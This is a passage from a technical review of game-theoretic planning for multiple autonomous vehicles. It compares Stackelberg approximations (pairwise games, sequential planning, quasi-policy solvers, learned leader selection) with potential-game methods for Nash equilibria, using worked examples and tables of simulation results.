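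Hu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on four one-tenth-scale trucks. A desktop computer chose the order and sent it to the trucks, which shared their planned paths by radio. At a roundabout, the computer made a truck that had been first in the order yield to two others that were about to enter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this goes against common traffic rules, but otherwise both entering trucks would have had to wait. A company could run its own fleet this way on private land. On a public road, a driver in the roundabout would not expect to yield, and might have no reason to accept a longer wait to lower the total cost.

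## Methods that keep leader-follower models tractable

Exact leader-follower planning is slow because each leader must also work out how its followers would respond to moves it will not end up making. Practical methods leave out some of this information. They may ignore how the followers affect each other, simplify the vehicles' motion, approximate the response functions, or omit the leader's influence on the followers altogether.

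### Splitting the scene into pairs

A planner can replace one game among $N$ vehicles with a two-player game for each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. If each vehicle has five possible accelerations, each leader-follower game takes 30 cost evaluations no matter how many other vehicles are nearby.

| Vehicles | Pairs | Evaluations for all pairs | Evaluations for one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
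| 4 | 6 | 180 | 780 |
| 6 | 15 | 450 | 19,530 |
| 8 | 28 | 840 | 488,280 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,350 | 12,207,030 |

Li, Yao and colleagues built a traffic simulator for uncontrolled intersections this way, with right-of-way rules that pick the leader of each pair. Each car follows a fixed path and chooses one of four accelerations for each of the next two seconds, so it has 16 plans. It decides between them as follows:

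1. Take one plan and one other car within 30 metres.
2. If the other car leads, find the plan's reward when the other car does the worst thing it could do.
3. If the other car follows, predict that it will choose its most cautious plan, meaning the one with the best worst case, and find the reward against that.
4. Do the same for every other car within range, and keep the lowest reward.
5. Repeat this for the other 15 plans and choose the one whose lowest reward is highest.

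The car carries out the first second of its plan and then decides again. Each decision takes at most 272 reward evaluations per neighbour, so ten cars that are all within range of each other need at most 24,480 in total. A ten-car leader-follower chain with 16 plans per car would need more than a trillion.

The computing time for each car grows in proportion to the number of cars, so the total for all cars grows with the square of that number. At four-way and five-way intersections, Li, Yao and colleagues found that the time per car rose more slowly as traffic increased, probably because many of the extra cars were out of range.

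The pairs share cars, so their solutions can contradict each other. Suppose car 1 is trying to merge in front of car 2, and car 3 is close behind car 2. The table shows the penalty car 2 receives for each choice in each two-player game if car 1 merges and car 3 holds its speed.

| Car 2's choice | Cost in the game with car 1 | Cost in the game with car 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 2 | 9 |
| Holds its speed | 8 | 1 |

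Car 2 brakes in its game with car 1 and holds its speed in its game with car 3, but it can only do one. If it judges each choice by the higher of its two costs, it holds its speed, because that cost is 8 for holding speed and 9 for braking. But car 1 has only solved its game with car 2, so it merges, expecting car 2 to brake.

If car 3 were further back, car 2's cost of braking in that game might be only 6. Car 2 would then brake, and car 3 would have made the wrong prediction. In a full three-car game, car 1 could determine whether car 2 could brake safely.

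The simulator's rules protect car 3 better than car 1, because a follower prepares for the worst its leader could do, while a leader assumes one particular response. Li, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a leader's prediction may be wrong because its follower is also responding to other cars. They argue that this matters little at an intersection, because a follower that wouldn't go first in the two-player game probably won't go first once it considers everyone else. This is plausible where each additional conflict is another reason to wait, but less convincing on a highway, where a car close behind is a reason not to brake.

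The method was tested in 100 simulations for each combination of intersection type and number of cars. At three-way and four-way intersections, every run with two or four cars succeeded, as did more than 90% of runs with up to ten cars. At five-way intersections, the success rate with ten cars was 84%. With six cars at a four-way intersection, 3% of runs ended in a collision or a deadlock, compared with almost half for an older method in which each car could only stop or go.

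Most of the collisions came from the rule for breaking deadlocks. When the first car in every lane has stopped and none plans to move, each edges forward with a probability of 25% per step if it would not hit a stationary car. With four such cars, there is a 42% chance that exactly one moves and a 26% chance that two or more do. With eight cars, the chance that two or more move rises to 63%. Cars that move at the same time may hit each other, even if each had a safe path past stationary traffic. Contradictory predictions therefore seem to have caused fewer crashes than this rule, although the cars never drove faster than 5 metres per second.

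To measure what is lost by using pairwise games, researchers need to solve the same traffic scenes with multi-player games too. The master's thesis *Nash, Stackelberg and hybrid games* does this for simulated intersection crossings. It compares pairwise and multi-player versions of both a Nash and a Stackelberg game on safety, travel efficiency and computing time. It also develops a hybrid of a Stackelberg game and a potential game.

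### A coarse long game and a detailed short one

Splitting a scene into pairs still leaves two-car games that are hard to solve if the cars can respond to each other at every step for several seconds. Fisac and colleagues reduce the work by having a strategic planner solve a simplified five-second game and a tactical planner handle only the next half second.

The detailed model of two cars on a highway has eight state variables, too many for a practical grid. The simpler version of the strategic game keeps three: the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed and the automated car's sideways position. It assumes that the human stays in the left lane, that both cars point roughly along a straight road, and that any sideways speed up to a limit can be reached instantly. Its grid has 73,831 points. A second version adds the human's sideways position, which increases the grid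 to 226,800 points.

The method has four steps:

1. Start with the last of ten half-second steps. For each grid point and each action of the automated car, predict how likely each human response is and compute the automated car's expected reward.
2. Keep the automated car's best action and its value, which is the expected reward from that point onwards. Then work backwards to the first step.
3. Store the resulting values in a look-up table.
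4. On the road, choose the half-second plan with the best total of immediate reward and stored value.

If the tactical plan has $M$ steps, the automated car maximises

$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_M + V(g(x_M)),$$

where $r_t$ is its reward at step $t$, $g$ converts the detailed state $x_M$ at the end of the plan into the coarse one, and $V$ is the stored value. Without the stored value, a planner that looks half a second ahead sees the immediate drawbacks of leaving a preferred lane but not the benefit of getting past a slower car.

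Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway. The automated car's goals were to drive slightly faster than the human, be ahead, and be in the left lane.

| Starting position of the automated car | Tactical planner alone | With the strategic value |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the right lane | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Behind, in the right lane | Overtakes but doesn't merge | Overtakes and merges |
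| Behind, in the same lane | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes |

To overtake from the same lane, the car with the three-variable strategic game reached almost 40 metres per second, about 5 above its target speed. With the four-variable game, it first drove up close behind the human driver, predicting that the driver would move over, and changed lanes itself only if that failed. The rewards in this case made tailgating worthwhile, and Fisac and colleagues note that how aggressively the car drives depends on the rewards its designers choose.

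Fisac and colleagues tested whether the strategic value helps simply because it lets the car look further ahead. They extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and gave it several starting guesses. The planner no longer ran in real time, and the car still failed to overtake. When the human drove at a constant 24 metres per second, the automated car braked abruptly and stayed behind, because at each step the planner predicted that the human would accelerate as hard as possible. The longer horizon did not correct the planner's mistake of treating the human as a follower who knew its whole plan and would adapt in advance.

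The successful version uses leadership only in the strategic game. To plan the next half second, the car alternates between improving its own plan and predicting the human driver's best response, without calculating how a change in its plan would change that response. This makes the half-second game closer to a Nash game. When Fisac and colleagues added that calculation, planning took substantially more computation and became more aggressive. In the merge from behind, the car moved over before it had passed the human, and the two collided.

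The result also depends on the model's setting for how reliably the human makes good choices. The automated car overtook at the standard setting but stayed behind when the setting was below 30% of that value. All the human drivers in these tests were simulated, and in the main tests the driver correctly predicted what the automated car would do over the next half second. The results explain well why the planner behaves as it does, but they don't show how often it would succeed in traffic.

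The method's computation still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so Fisac and colleagues limit it to two. Another human-driven car would add a distance, a sideways position and a relative speed to the four-variable grid. If each new variable had as many grid values as its existing counterpart, the grid would become 18,900 times larger, with about 4.3 billion points. A planner could instead store one table for each pair of vehicles, but it would then face the same contradictions as other pairwise methods.

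### Planning one vehicle at a time

Branch and Play, the algorithm that searches for the best order, uses sequential trajectory planning, which needs neither the large grid nor the separate pairs. Each vehicle avoids the paths already planned for those before it in the order and ignores those after it.

Write $z_i$ for vehicle $i$'s path, $J_i^{\text{own}}$ for the cost that depends only on that path, and $\ell_{ij}$ for the collision penalty between vehicles $i$ and $j$. Vehicle $i$ minimises

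$$J_i^{\text{own}}(z_i) + \sum_{j \text{ before } i} \ell_{ij}(z_i, z_j).$$

The other paths in this sum are fixed, so each vehicle solves an ordinary single-vehicle problem. Ten vehicles require ten such problems, and the method never revises a plan. Hu and colleagues report that the computing time grows linearly with the number of vehicles, but later vehicles have more paths to avoid, so the total number of collision terms still grows with the number of pairs of vehicles.

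Hu and colleagues prove that the result is a local Stackelberg equilibrium if vehicles affect each other only through collision penalties that are equal within each pair, and two further conditions hold:

- Each vehicle finds a path that is locally best, given the paths planned before it.
- Followers are cautious. No follower could reduce its collision penalties further by changing its path slightly, even if the leader's path also changed slightly.

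Under these conditions, the leader would consider its followers only to reduce the risk of a collision. But the followers are already doing everything they can locally to reduce that risk, so the leader can't gain by adjusting its path. Hu and colleagues call this "neutralized courtesy". The leader therefore no longer needs a response function to plan its path.

The leader can therefore influence the followers only by making them avoid it. It can't slow down to get a follower to open a gap, and it has no reason to make room for a follower even when that would lower the total delay. Le Cleac'h and colleagues criticised open-loop Stackelberg games with shared collision constraints for the same behaviour. Sequential planning has this limitation in exchange for faster computation.

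The earlier ramp example shows the risk of having each car ignore those after it. With this simplification, car 1 merges and car 2 moves left. A patient driver in car 3 slows down, and the outcome is the same as in the exact chain. An impatient driver holds speed, which causes a near miss. In the exact chain, the cars ahead would foresee this, so car 1 would wait and car 2 would stay in its lane.

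The caution requirement is also strict, excluding even a driver who accepts a slightly smaller gap to save time, because waiting longer would lower the collision penalty. The requirement is easier to meet if followers keep entirely clear, so that their penalty is already zero. Hu and colleagues show that they can relax it if every player puts safety strictly before all its other goals.

Sequential planning can sometimes find the exact answer even when these conditions don't hold. In the gap-sharing game, a first car that ignored the others would maximise $x(1-x)$ and claim half the gap. Each later car would claim half of what remained. These shares match the exact chain because later cars halve the remaining space whatever the first car claims, which scales down the first car's gain without changing its best claim.

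Planning in order can also fail to find collision-free paths when they exist. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing this for the classical version, and their proof doesn't rule it out. For example, a truck that plans first might stop where it blocks the only way out for a second truck, although both could have left if the first had stopped a few metres further on. Each vehicle must also know the plans made before its own, which is reasonable for a fleet connected by radio but not for human drivers.

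### Keeping only the slopes of the responses

A merging driver often wants to influence the next driver. Khan and colleagues preserve this influence but simplify how the leader predicts it, using a quasi-policy approximation that keeps the first derivative of each follower's response and sets the higher derivatives to zero. This stops the order of the derivatives from rising with each level of the hierarchy.

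The solver starts from a guess for every vehicle's plan and builds the KKT conditions from the last vehicle in the order to the first, as in the exact method. When it puts a follower's slope into a leader's conditions, it treats that slope as constant instead of differentiating it again. It then solves one linear system for all the vehicles, moves their plans part or all of the way to the solution, and repeats.

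When vehicles choose simultaneously, each one's optimality conditions treat the others' plans as fixed, as in a Nash solver. The same program can therefore handle a Nash game, a leader-follower chain or a mixture of the two.

A game with three numbers shows what the approximation does. Suppose car 3's best response is $u_3 = u_2^2/2$, and the other cars' costs are

$$J_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_2-u_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_3, \qquad J_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2^2.$$

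The slope of car 3's response is $u_2$, so car 2's condition is

$$u_2 - u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 = 0,$$

which gives $u_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}u_1$. Car 2 therefore changes its choice by two thirds as much as car 1 does. The approximation treats the slope of car 3's response as constant when it differentiates this condition, so it drops the contribution from the last term and concludes that car 2 would change by the same amount as car 1.

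| Method | Car 1's choice | Car 2's choice | Cost to car 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chain | 0.692 | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Quasi-policy | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| Nash | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Car 1 overestimates its influence and chooses a number that is 13% too low, but its cost is only 4% higher than in the exact solution, and it keeps most of the benefit of leading. The error could be much larger if the response curved more sharply.

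If all costs are quadratic and all constraints are linear equations, the responses are linear and the approximation is exact. Khan and colleagues show that the solver then finishes in one full step. Otherwise, their proof that it converges near a solution requires, among other conditions,

$$D\delta < 1.$$

Here $\delta$ limits how far the approximate matrix in the linear system can be from the exact one, and $D$ limits how much solving that system can magnify an error. If $D\delta$ is below 1, each iteration far from a solution can reduce the error by at least a fixed amount. Close to a solution, each iteration can multiply the error by at most $(1+D\delta)/2$. From there, reducing the error a thousandfold would take at most 10 iterations if $D\delta$ is 0, 25 if it is 0.5 and 135 if it is 0.9.

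Small higher derivatives make convergence more likely. But convergence doesn't guarantee an exact equilibrium, because the error measures only how well the plans satisfy the approximate conditions.

The computation grows polynomially with the number of vehicles, whereas an exact search grows exponentially. The number of operations needed to build the conditions for a chain of $N$ vehicles grows with $N^2$, and the time for the linear solve depends on the number of unknowns. With ten time steps and the vehicle model from the convoy merge, each vehicle has 60 variables and 40 multipliers for its motion. A leader also has 60 multipliers for each vehicle below it. A four-car chain therefore has 760 unknowns, compared with 400 for the Nash game, and a ten-car chain has 3,700, compared with 1,000. If the matrices were dense, the linear solve for the ten-car chain would take about 50 times as long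 as for the Nash game.

Khan and colleagues also ran the solver on three small ground robots. A pursuer tried to reach a target, a guard tried to keep the pursuer away, and the target headed for a goal while staying close to the guard. The solver planned one second ahead in ten steps. Over 93 runs on a laptop processor, it took 13.6 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 milliseconds.

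This is easily fast enough for driving, but the experiment was an easy test of the approximation. The robots' costs were quadratic and their simplified motion was linear, so the approximation was exact. The order of play also had only two levels in both of the inconsistent descriptions that Khan and colleagues give. The guard leads one robot in the text and both in a caption.

The four-vehicle convoy merge was harder because it had up to four levels, curved costs and nonlinear motion. In ten runs from random starting states with one fixed order of play, the error shrank steadily. On another test problem, the program's answer matched the one from the specialised solver by Li, Sojoudi and colleagues. That solver also drops the higher derivatives, so the match suggests that the program works correctly but is little guide to the size of the approximation error.

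The approach also restricts which games a planner can represent. Each vehicle can have only one direct leader, so the planner can't model a car that must respond to two others choosing simultaneously. All constraints must be equations, so the planner discourages collisions with a penalty instead of forbidding them. Khan and colleagues plan to remove both restrictions.

### Learning whom to follow

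Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to choose leaders separately for each car, which neither sequential planning nor the quasi-policy solver does. In their method, Topology-conditioned Stackelberg Coordination (*TSC*), each car treats a few of its neighbours as leaders, so the cars never have to agree on an order for the whole scene.

The training simulator records where every car goes, which makes it possible to measure how strongly two paths weave together. From one car's point of view, let $\Delta(h)$ be the sideways gap between the two paths at step $h$. The weaving score for two successive steps is

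$$\frac{\min(|\Delta(h)|,\ |\Delta(h+1)|)}{\varepsilon + \max(0,\ -\Delta(h)\,\Delta(h+1))},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. A low score means that the paths are close together and probably crossing. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, gaps of 0.5 and −0.5 metres give a score of 1.9, because the sign changes as the paths cross. Gaps of 0.5 and 0.4 metres give a score of 40.

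For each pair of cars, the method compares the lowest score from each car's point of view and converts the two scores into a probability that the first car should yield. The formula doesn't directly include which car arrives first, so there is no obvious reason for it to match the usual right of way. The method also gives each car a single priority number, which produces a ranking without cycles, and trains the network to make the pairwise probabilities agree with these numbers.

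On the road, each car follows these steps:

1. Observe four neighbours and estimate the probability that it should yield to each.
2. Keep the two neighbours with the highest probabilities.
3. Treat those with a probability clearly above 50% as leaders.
4. Feed its own state, its priority and the two neighbours' features into the network, which chooses an acceleration and a steering command.

The leader-follower structure is used during training, when a second network predicts the leaders' next actions and uses them to estimate how well the follower will do. The car doesn't solve a game while driving. Each car always considers four neighbours, so the computation per car stays the same as traffic grows, and the total grows linearly with the number of cars.

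This method does not solve for how a car's followers would respond to each of its possible moves, which is the calculation that defines a Stackelberg leader. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues explicitly aim for the follower's side of the game, in which a car learns to respond to its leaders. A car may still learn from experience that other cars usually give way. The cars also estimate their priorities separately, so two of them could each decide to lead, or each decide to follow.

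Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared TSC with three other learned methods. MFPO replaces the individual neighbours with an average, SigmaRL has all the cars choose simultaneously, and XP-MARL has them act in an order set by a central controller. Each simulated run lasted one minute and was divided into 1,200 steps. The table shows the collision rate, which is the percentage of steps in which any car was touching another car plus the percentage in which any car was touching the edge of the road.

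| Scene | Cars | MFPO | SigmaRL | XP-MARL | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloverleaf interchange | 20 | 1.71% | 1.67% | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Skewed intersection | 8 | 7.75% | 6.40% | 1.66% | 0.99% |
| On-ramp merge | 8 | 4.37% | 4.28% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| Looped bypass | 8 | 5.57% | 5.06% | 0.62% | 0.10% |

TSC had the lowest collision rate in every scene, and its cars drove fastest in all but the bypass, so it did not avoid collisions simply by driving slowly. XP-MARL already achieved much of the improvement over SigmaRL, which suggests that ordering the cars' decisions accounts for a large part of it. TSC reduced collisions further than XP-MARL, without a central controller.

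The road layouts differ between the 8-car and 20-car tests, so the lower rate with 20 cars doesn't show that more traffic is safer. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues varied the number of cars in the same scenes, collision rates rose with traffic density, rapidly for MFPO and SigmaRL and most slowly for TSC.

Even TSC's rates would be unacceptable on a road. A rate of 0.99% means about 12 steps with contact, or 0.6 seconds, in each minute of simulated traffic. A long collision is counted at every step it lasts, so we can't work out the number of separate crashes from these rates.

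Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Cloverleaf | Skewed intersection | On-ramp merge | Looped bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.07% | 0.99% | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| Random priorities | 0.30% | 1.62% | 1.11% | 1.79% |
| No leader-follower training | 0.27% | 1.08% | 0.78% | 1.91% |
| All observed neighbours kept | 1.00% | 2.92% | 0.97% | 1.87% |

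Random priorities did worse than learned ones in every scene, so the weaving scores seem to contain useful information about who should yield. Leader-follower training made a large difference in the merge and the bypass, but hardly any at the skewed intersection. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues write that keeping all the neighbours gave the worst results in every scene, but their figures show this only for the cloverleaf and the skewed intersection. Random priorities did worse than keeping all the neighbours in the merge, and removing leader-follower training did worse in the bypass.

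Of the numbers of neighbours tested, keeping two per car worked best. With only one, a car could miss a second vehicle on a conflicting path, and with three or five, less relevant vehicles made training less stable. In these scenes, ignoring most of the traffic therefore made driving safer and reduced computation.

All the cars in these tests ran the same network, which makes it easier for them to settle on compatible roles than it would be among human drivers. The network also learned to reverse occasionally to resolve conflicts, which would be dangerous with a human driver close behind. The network has no hard safety constraints, which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues leave to future work.

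## Methods that keep simultaneous models tractable

A Nash solver avoids the nested optimization problems of a leader-follower chain, but it still has to fit each car's plan to all the others. Its iterations may cycle, and it may find a different equilibrium from the one the other drivers are playing. Some planners address this by choosing cost functions that let them solve for all the cars' plans by minimizing a single function. Others save time by reusing earlier solutions or leaving some cars out of the game.

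### One function in place of many costs

In a potential game, one shared function changes by exactly as much as a car's own cost whenever that car alone changes its plan. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, show that driving costs have this property if they take the form

$$J_i = S_i(u_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} P_{ij}(u_i, u_j), \qquad P_{ij}(u_i,u_j) = P_{ji}(u_j,u_i).$$

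The own term $S_i$ covers matters such as speed and comfort, and can be different for every car. The pair term $P_{ij}$ is a penalty that falls equally on both cars, usually for getting too close. The potential counts every own term once and every pair once:

$$F = \sum_i S_i(u_i) + \sum_{i<j} P_{ij}(u_i,u_j).$$

If car 1 changes its plan, only its own term and its pair terms change. $J_1$ and $F$ each contain these terms once, so both change by the same amount. A joint plan that minimises $F$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because any car that could lower its own cost by switching plans would also lower $F$. The planner can solve one minimisation instead of $N$ coupled ones.

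The go-or-yield costs fit this form. Suppose a car's own cost is 2 for the delay if it yields and 0 if it goes. The pair term then adds 10 to each car's cost if both go, 1 if only one goes, and 2 if both yield.

| Outcome | Own terms | Pair term | Potential | Potential, with both going set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0 + 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only car 1 goes | 0 + 2 | 1 | 3 | −7 |
| Only car 2 goes | 2 + 0 | 1 | 3 | −7 |
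| Both yield | 2 + 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 |

Only differences in the potential matter, so the last column is easier to use. If both cars are going and car 2 switches to yielding, its cost falls from 10 to 3 and the potential falls by 7. If car 1 then yields too, its cost rises from 1 to 4 and the potential rises by 3.

The two best outcomes both have a potential of −7, so minimising the potential does not determine which car goes first. Two identical controllers can each minimise it correctly but pick different minima, so that both cars yield. This may explain the standstill Kataria and colleagues saw on hardware. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues add a small random number to each car's cost to prevent this. If the two cars draw their numbers separately, each in effect picks one of the two minima at random, so they still disagree half the time. Repeated planning gives them more chances to agree, but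 in half of the disagreements both cars start to go.

### The potential is not the total cost

The sum of all the cars' costs counts every pair term twice, once for each car, but the potential counts it once. Minimising the potential therefore gives less weight to the trouble that cars cause each other than minimising the sum would. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues are thus only partly right to describe the potential as a "social cost" and to argue that a planner that minimises it is considerate of others.

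The gap-sharing game shows the difference. With two cars, each car's cost is $-x_i + x_i^2 + x_1x_2$, which has the required form, and the potential is

$$F = -x_1 - x_2 + x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2.$$

The potential is lowest when each car claims 1/3. This is the Nash equilibrium, and each car gains 1/9. If the cars instead minimised their total cost, each would claim 1/4 and gain 1/8. The potential makes the Nash equilibrium easier to compute, but each car still gains less than it would if they cooperated.

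The potential in this game is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), so it has only one minimum and the game has only one equilibrium. In real driving games, collision costs usually give the potential several local minima, such as one for passing ahead of another car and one for passing behind it, so a solver may find only a local equilibrium.

### Finding the minimum without trying everything

When each of $N$ cars chooses from a list of $m$ actions, an exhaustive search for the minimum still takes $m^N$ evaluations. In one highway test, Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues gave each of five cars seven accelerations and three lane choices, which makes 21 actions per car and about 4.1 million joint actions.

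Player-by-player descent avoids evaluating every joint action. The planner switches one car to the action that lowers the potential most, then does the same for the next car, repeating until no change to a single car's action lowers it further. In one sweep over the five cars, the planner evaluates 105 actions. Since the potential and the car's own cost change together, this procedure is the same as iterated best response, but it is guaranteed to end because every change lowers the potential, so the cars can never return to an earlier joint action, and there are only finitely many joint actions.

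With continuous controls, the improvements could continue forever, each smaller than the last. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues therefore accept a change only if it lowers the car's cost by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. If the potential starts 100 above its minimum and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, there can be at most 1,000 changes. The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which no car could lower its cost by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its plan alone.

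The guarantee holds only if the cars take turns. In the three-car gap game, the potential starts at 0, when no car claims space. As the cars respond one after another, it falls to −0.25, −0.31 and −0.33, toward a minimum of −0.375. If they respond simultaneously, they cycle between claims of 0 and 1/2, and the potential stays at 0.

Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues compared the two ways of solving the game in a simulated intersection with five cars. The car under test had a target speed of 5 metres per second and could use any acceleration between −3 and 3 metres per second squared. They ran simulations from 5,000 random starting positions for each type of behaviour by the other cars.

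| | Minimising the potential | Taking turns to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions when the others play the equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions when the others hold their speed | 0 | 61 |
| Collisions when the others accelerate at random | 14 | 106 |
| Mean computing time | 0.07 s | 0.24 s |
| Longest computing time | 0.28 s | 0.93 s |

They attribute the difference in collisions to the choice of equilibrium. Minimising the potential aims for the equilibrium with the lowest potential, while taking turns can stop at any equilibrium. The safer method also drove more slowly, at 3.2 metres per second against 3.7 when the other cars held their speed, so part of its advantage may be caution. The turn-taking method's slowest decisions took longer than the half second between decisions.

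Taking turns was slower here, even though each step is a smaller problem, because the planner had to run a genetic algorithm separately for every car in every sweep. A genetic algorithm is a general search method that improves a population of candidate solutions. It isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum, so the proof that the result is an equilibrium doesn't strictly cover these runs.

The same study reports that a controller trained by reinforcement learning hit another car in 2,403 of the 5,000 runs with constant-speed traffic, while a potential-game planner hit none. But the learned controller had trained only with cars that reacted to collision threats, and it drove at 4.9 metres per second, while the potential-game planner averaged 3.1. The result is good evidence that the potential-game planner can cope with drivers who ignore it, but weak evidence about which approach is better.

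### Hard constraints on collisions

Collision avoidance can also be left out of the costs and imposed as a constraint that all agents share. *Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games* (Bhatt, Jia and Mehr, 2022) does this for agents whose costs depend only on their own motion. The potential is then the sum of the individual costs. A joint plan that minimises this sum within the constraints is an equilibrium, since no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan while still avoiding the others.

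Shared constraints allow many equilibria, and this method finds particular ones. In the earlier case, two cars are 8 metres apart and must be 10 metres apart. If each car's cost is the square of the distance it moves, the sum of the costs is lowest when each car moves 1 metre. Giving both cars equal multipliers, as ALGAMES does, produces the same answer. If the designer counts car 1's cost three times in the sum, car 1 moves 0.5 metres and car 2 moves 1.5 metres. That is also an equilibrium, because multiplying a car's whole cost by 3 doesn't change its best response. The weights therefore determine how far each car moves, and the designer has to choose them, even if only by making them equal.

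In a follow-up, Bhatt and colleagues compared this method with two general game solvers. Four simulated robots started at the corners of a 3-metre square and swapped places diagonally, staying at least 0.3 metres apart. Each solver received the same 200 random starting conditions and the same initial guesses.

| Solver | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the potential | 26 ms | 34 ms |
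| PATH | 248 ms | 302 ms |
| ALGAMES | 577 ms | 28 ms |

PATH failed to converge in 11 of the 200 cases, which its mean excludes. Bhatt and colleagues attribute its difficulties to the scene's symmetry, which makes it hard to settle which robot goes which way. The potential method was about 22 times as fast as ALGAMES on average, but its large standard deviation means some plans took much longer than 26 milliseconds. All the tests used four robots, so they show how much time the potential method saves in one scene but not how computing time grows with the number of robots.

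The single problem has as many variables as the original game, since it still contains all the cars' plans, and it keeps a collision constraint for every pair of cars at every time step. It is faster to solve because engineers have spent decades improving software for single optimisation problems, and because such a solver can check whether each iteration lowers the potential, while a general Nash solver has no single number to check.

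### When drivers weigh collisions differently

The pair terms have to be equal for both cars, but a cautious driver may care about a near miss more than an aggressive one does. With only two cars, this is easy to fix. Suppose car 1 multiplies the shared penalty $P$ by $c_1$ and car 2 multiplies it by $c_2$, with both numbers positive. Bhatt and colleagues use the potential

$$F = c_2 S_1 + c_1 S_2 + c_1 c_2 P.$$

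When car 1 changes its plan, $F$ changes by $c_2$ times the change in car 1's cost. $F$ and that cost always move in the same direction, so minimising $F$ still gives a Nash equilibrium. A game with such a function is called a weighted potential game.

Bhatt and colleagues extend this to more cars in two cases. In the first, each driver has its own level of caution and applies it equally to all the others. In the second, all drivers agree on how cautious to be around each particular vehicle, such as a truck. The same algebra works if a driver's weight is its caution multiplied by the other vehicle's danger. In their simulation of three robots, the one that gave much more weight to keeping its distance deviated furthest from its direct path.

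Other patterns of weights break the method. For three cars, let $c_{ij}$ be the weight that car $i$ gives to a collision with car $j$. Scaling each car's cost can make all the pair terms equal only if

$$c_{12}\,c_{23}\,c_{31} = c_{21}\,c_{32}\,c_{13}.$$

Suppose cars 1, 2 and 3 are driving in that order, and every driver gives a weight of 2 to the cars ahead and 1 to the cars behind. The left side is 2 and the right side is 4, so the condition fails even though the rule is reasonable. If cars 1 and 3 are too far apart to affect each other, the condition no longer applies and the weighted potential works again. The number of independent conditions grows from none for two cars to three for four cars and 36 for ten.

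A race has a more basic problem, because one car gains by staying close to its opponent's line and the other gains by avoiding it. Their pair terms have opposite signs, so no positive weights can make them match. This is consistent with the earlier race between an overtaking car and a blocking one, which had no pure equilibrium.

A planner can still approximate such a game by replacing the two different penalties in each pair of cars with their average. If the penalties in each pair differ by at most $d$, averaging changes any car's total cost by at most $(N-1)d/2$. At an equilibrium of the averaged game, then, no car could save more than $(N-1)d$ in the original game by changing its plan. With four cars and $d = 0.2$, no car could save more than 0.6, which may or may not be small compared with the other costs.

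*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2023) extends potential games to scenes with unequal interactions. It also derives margins for how far the other drivers' real cost functions can differ from the assumed ones. Such margins matter for every method here because no planner knows the real functions exactly.

### Why a leader can't minimise the potential

The potential function tracks changes in a car's cost only while the other cars' plans stay fixed. A leader benefits from committing first because its followers change their plans in response, and the potential function does not capture how those changes affect the leader's cost.

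In the two-car gap game, each car's Nash share is 1/3. Suppose car 1 claims an extra 0.01. If car 2's share stays fixed, car 1's gain falls by 0.0001 and the potential rises by the same amount. If car 2 responds by shrinking its claim, car 1's gain instead rises by 0.0016. A planner that minimised the potential would therefore keep car 1 at 1/3, even though a leader should claim 1/2.

Once a single leader has committed, however, its followers play a simultaneous game, which has its own potential if their costs have the required form. The planner can minimise this potential once for each leader action. The potential also guarantees that the followers' sweeps of best responses settle, whereas without one they might never do so.

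The potential-function method doesn't extend to a chain of leaders and followers. After car 1 commits, car 2 still has to anticipate car 3, so car 2 is also a leader and the potential omits part of car 2's cost. Only the last car can use the method, which doesn't help because that car already has an ordinary single-car problem.

Feedback strategies cause similar trouble even when all the cars choose simultaneously. Suppose car 2's rule is to brake whenever car 1 comes within ten metres. If car 1 moves that close, car 2 brakes, which changes car 2's own term $S_2$. That term is part of the potential but not of car 1's cost, so the potential and car 1's cost no longer change by the same amount. Bhatt and colleagues use open-loop plans and replan often to approximate feedback. They leave to future work the question of whether potential games can also produce feedback equilibria efficiently.

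Markov potential games require a function that tracks each car's cost when that car changes its whole feedback rule. Equal collision penalties alone don't guarantee that such a function exists. Kataria and colleagues list a 2026 study by Yan and Liu that applies these games to driving through multi-agent learning. They note that researchers have evaluated such extensions of potential games mainly in numerical simulations.

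### Spreading the work over successive plans

A planner that runs several times a second solves nearly the same game each time, so it can stop before reaching the exact solution and continue from there at the next step. Liu and Liu do this in their five-car intersection test, usually with two or three iterations for each new plan.

Each iteration is a Newton step on the potential. Let $u$ contain all the cars' controls. The planner computes the gradient $\nabla F(u)$ and the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2 F(u)$, then solves

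$$\nabla^2 F(u)\,\Delta u = -\nabla F(u)$$

and moves to $u + \Delta u$, cutting back any acceleration that exceeds its limit. A cheaper variant, the Newton-Kantorovich method, computes the matrix once per planning step and reuses it for the remaining iterations.

An example with a single control illustrates the variant's drawback. Suppose the previous solution was $u = 1$ and the best control in the new game satisfies $u^2 = 2$, so $u \approx 1.41421$.

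| Iteration | Newton | Newton-Kantorovich |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
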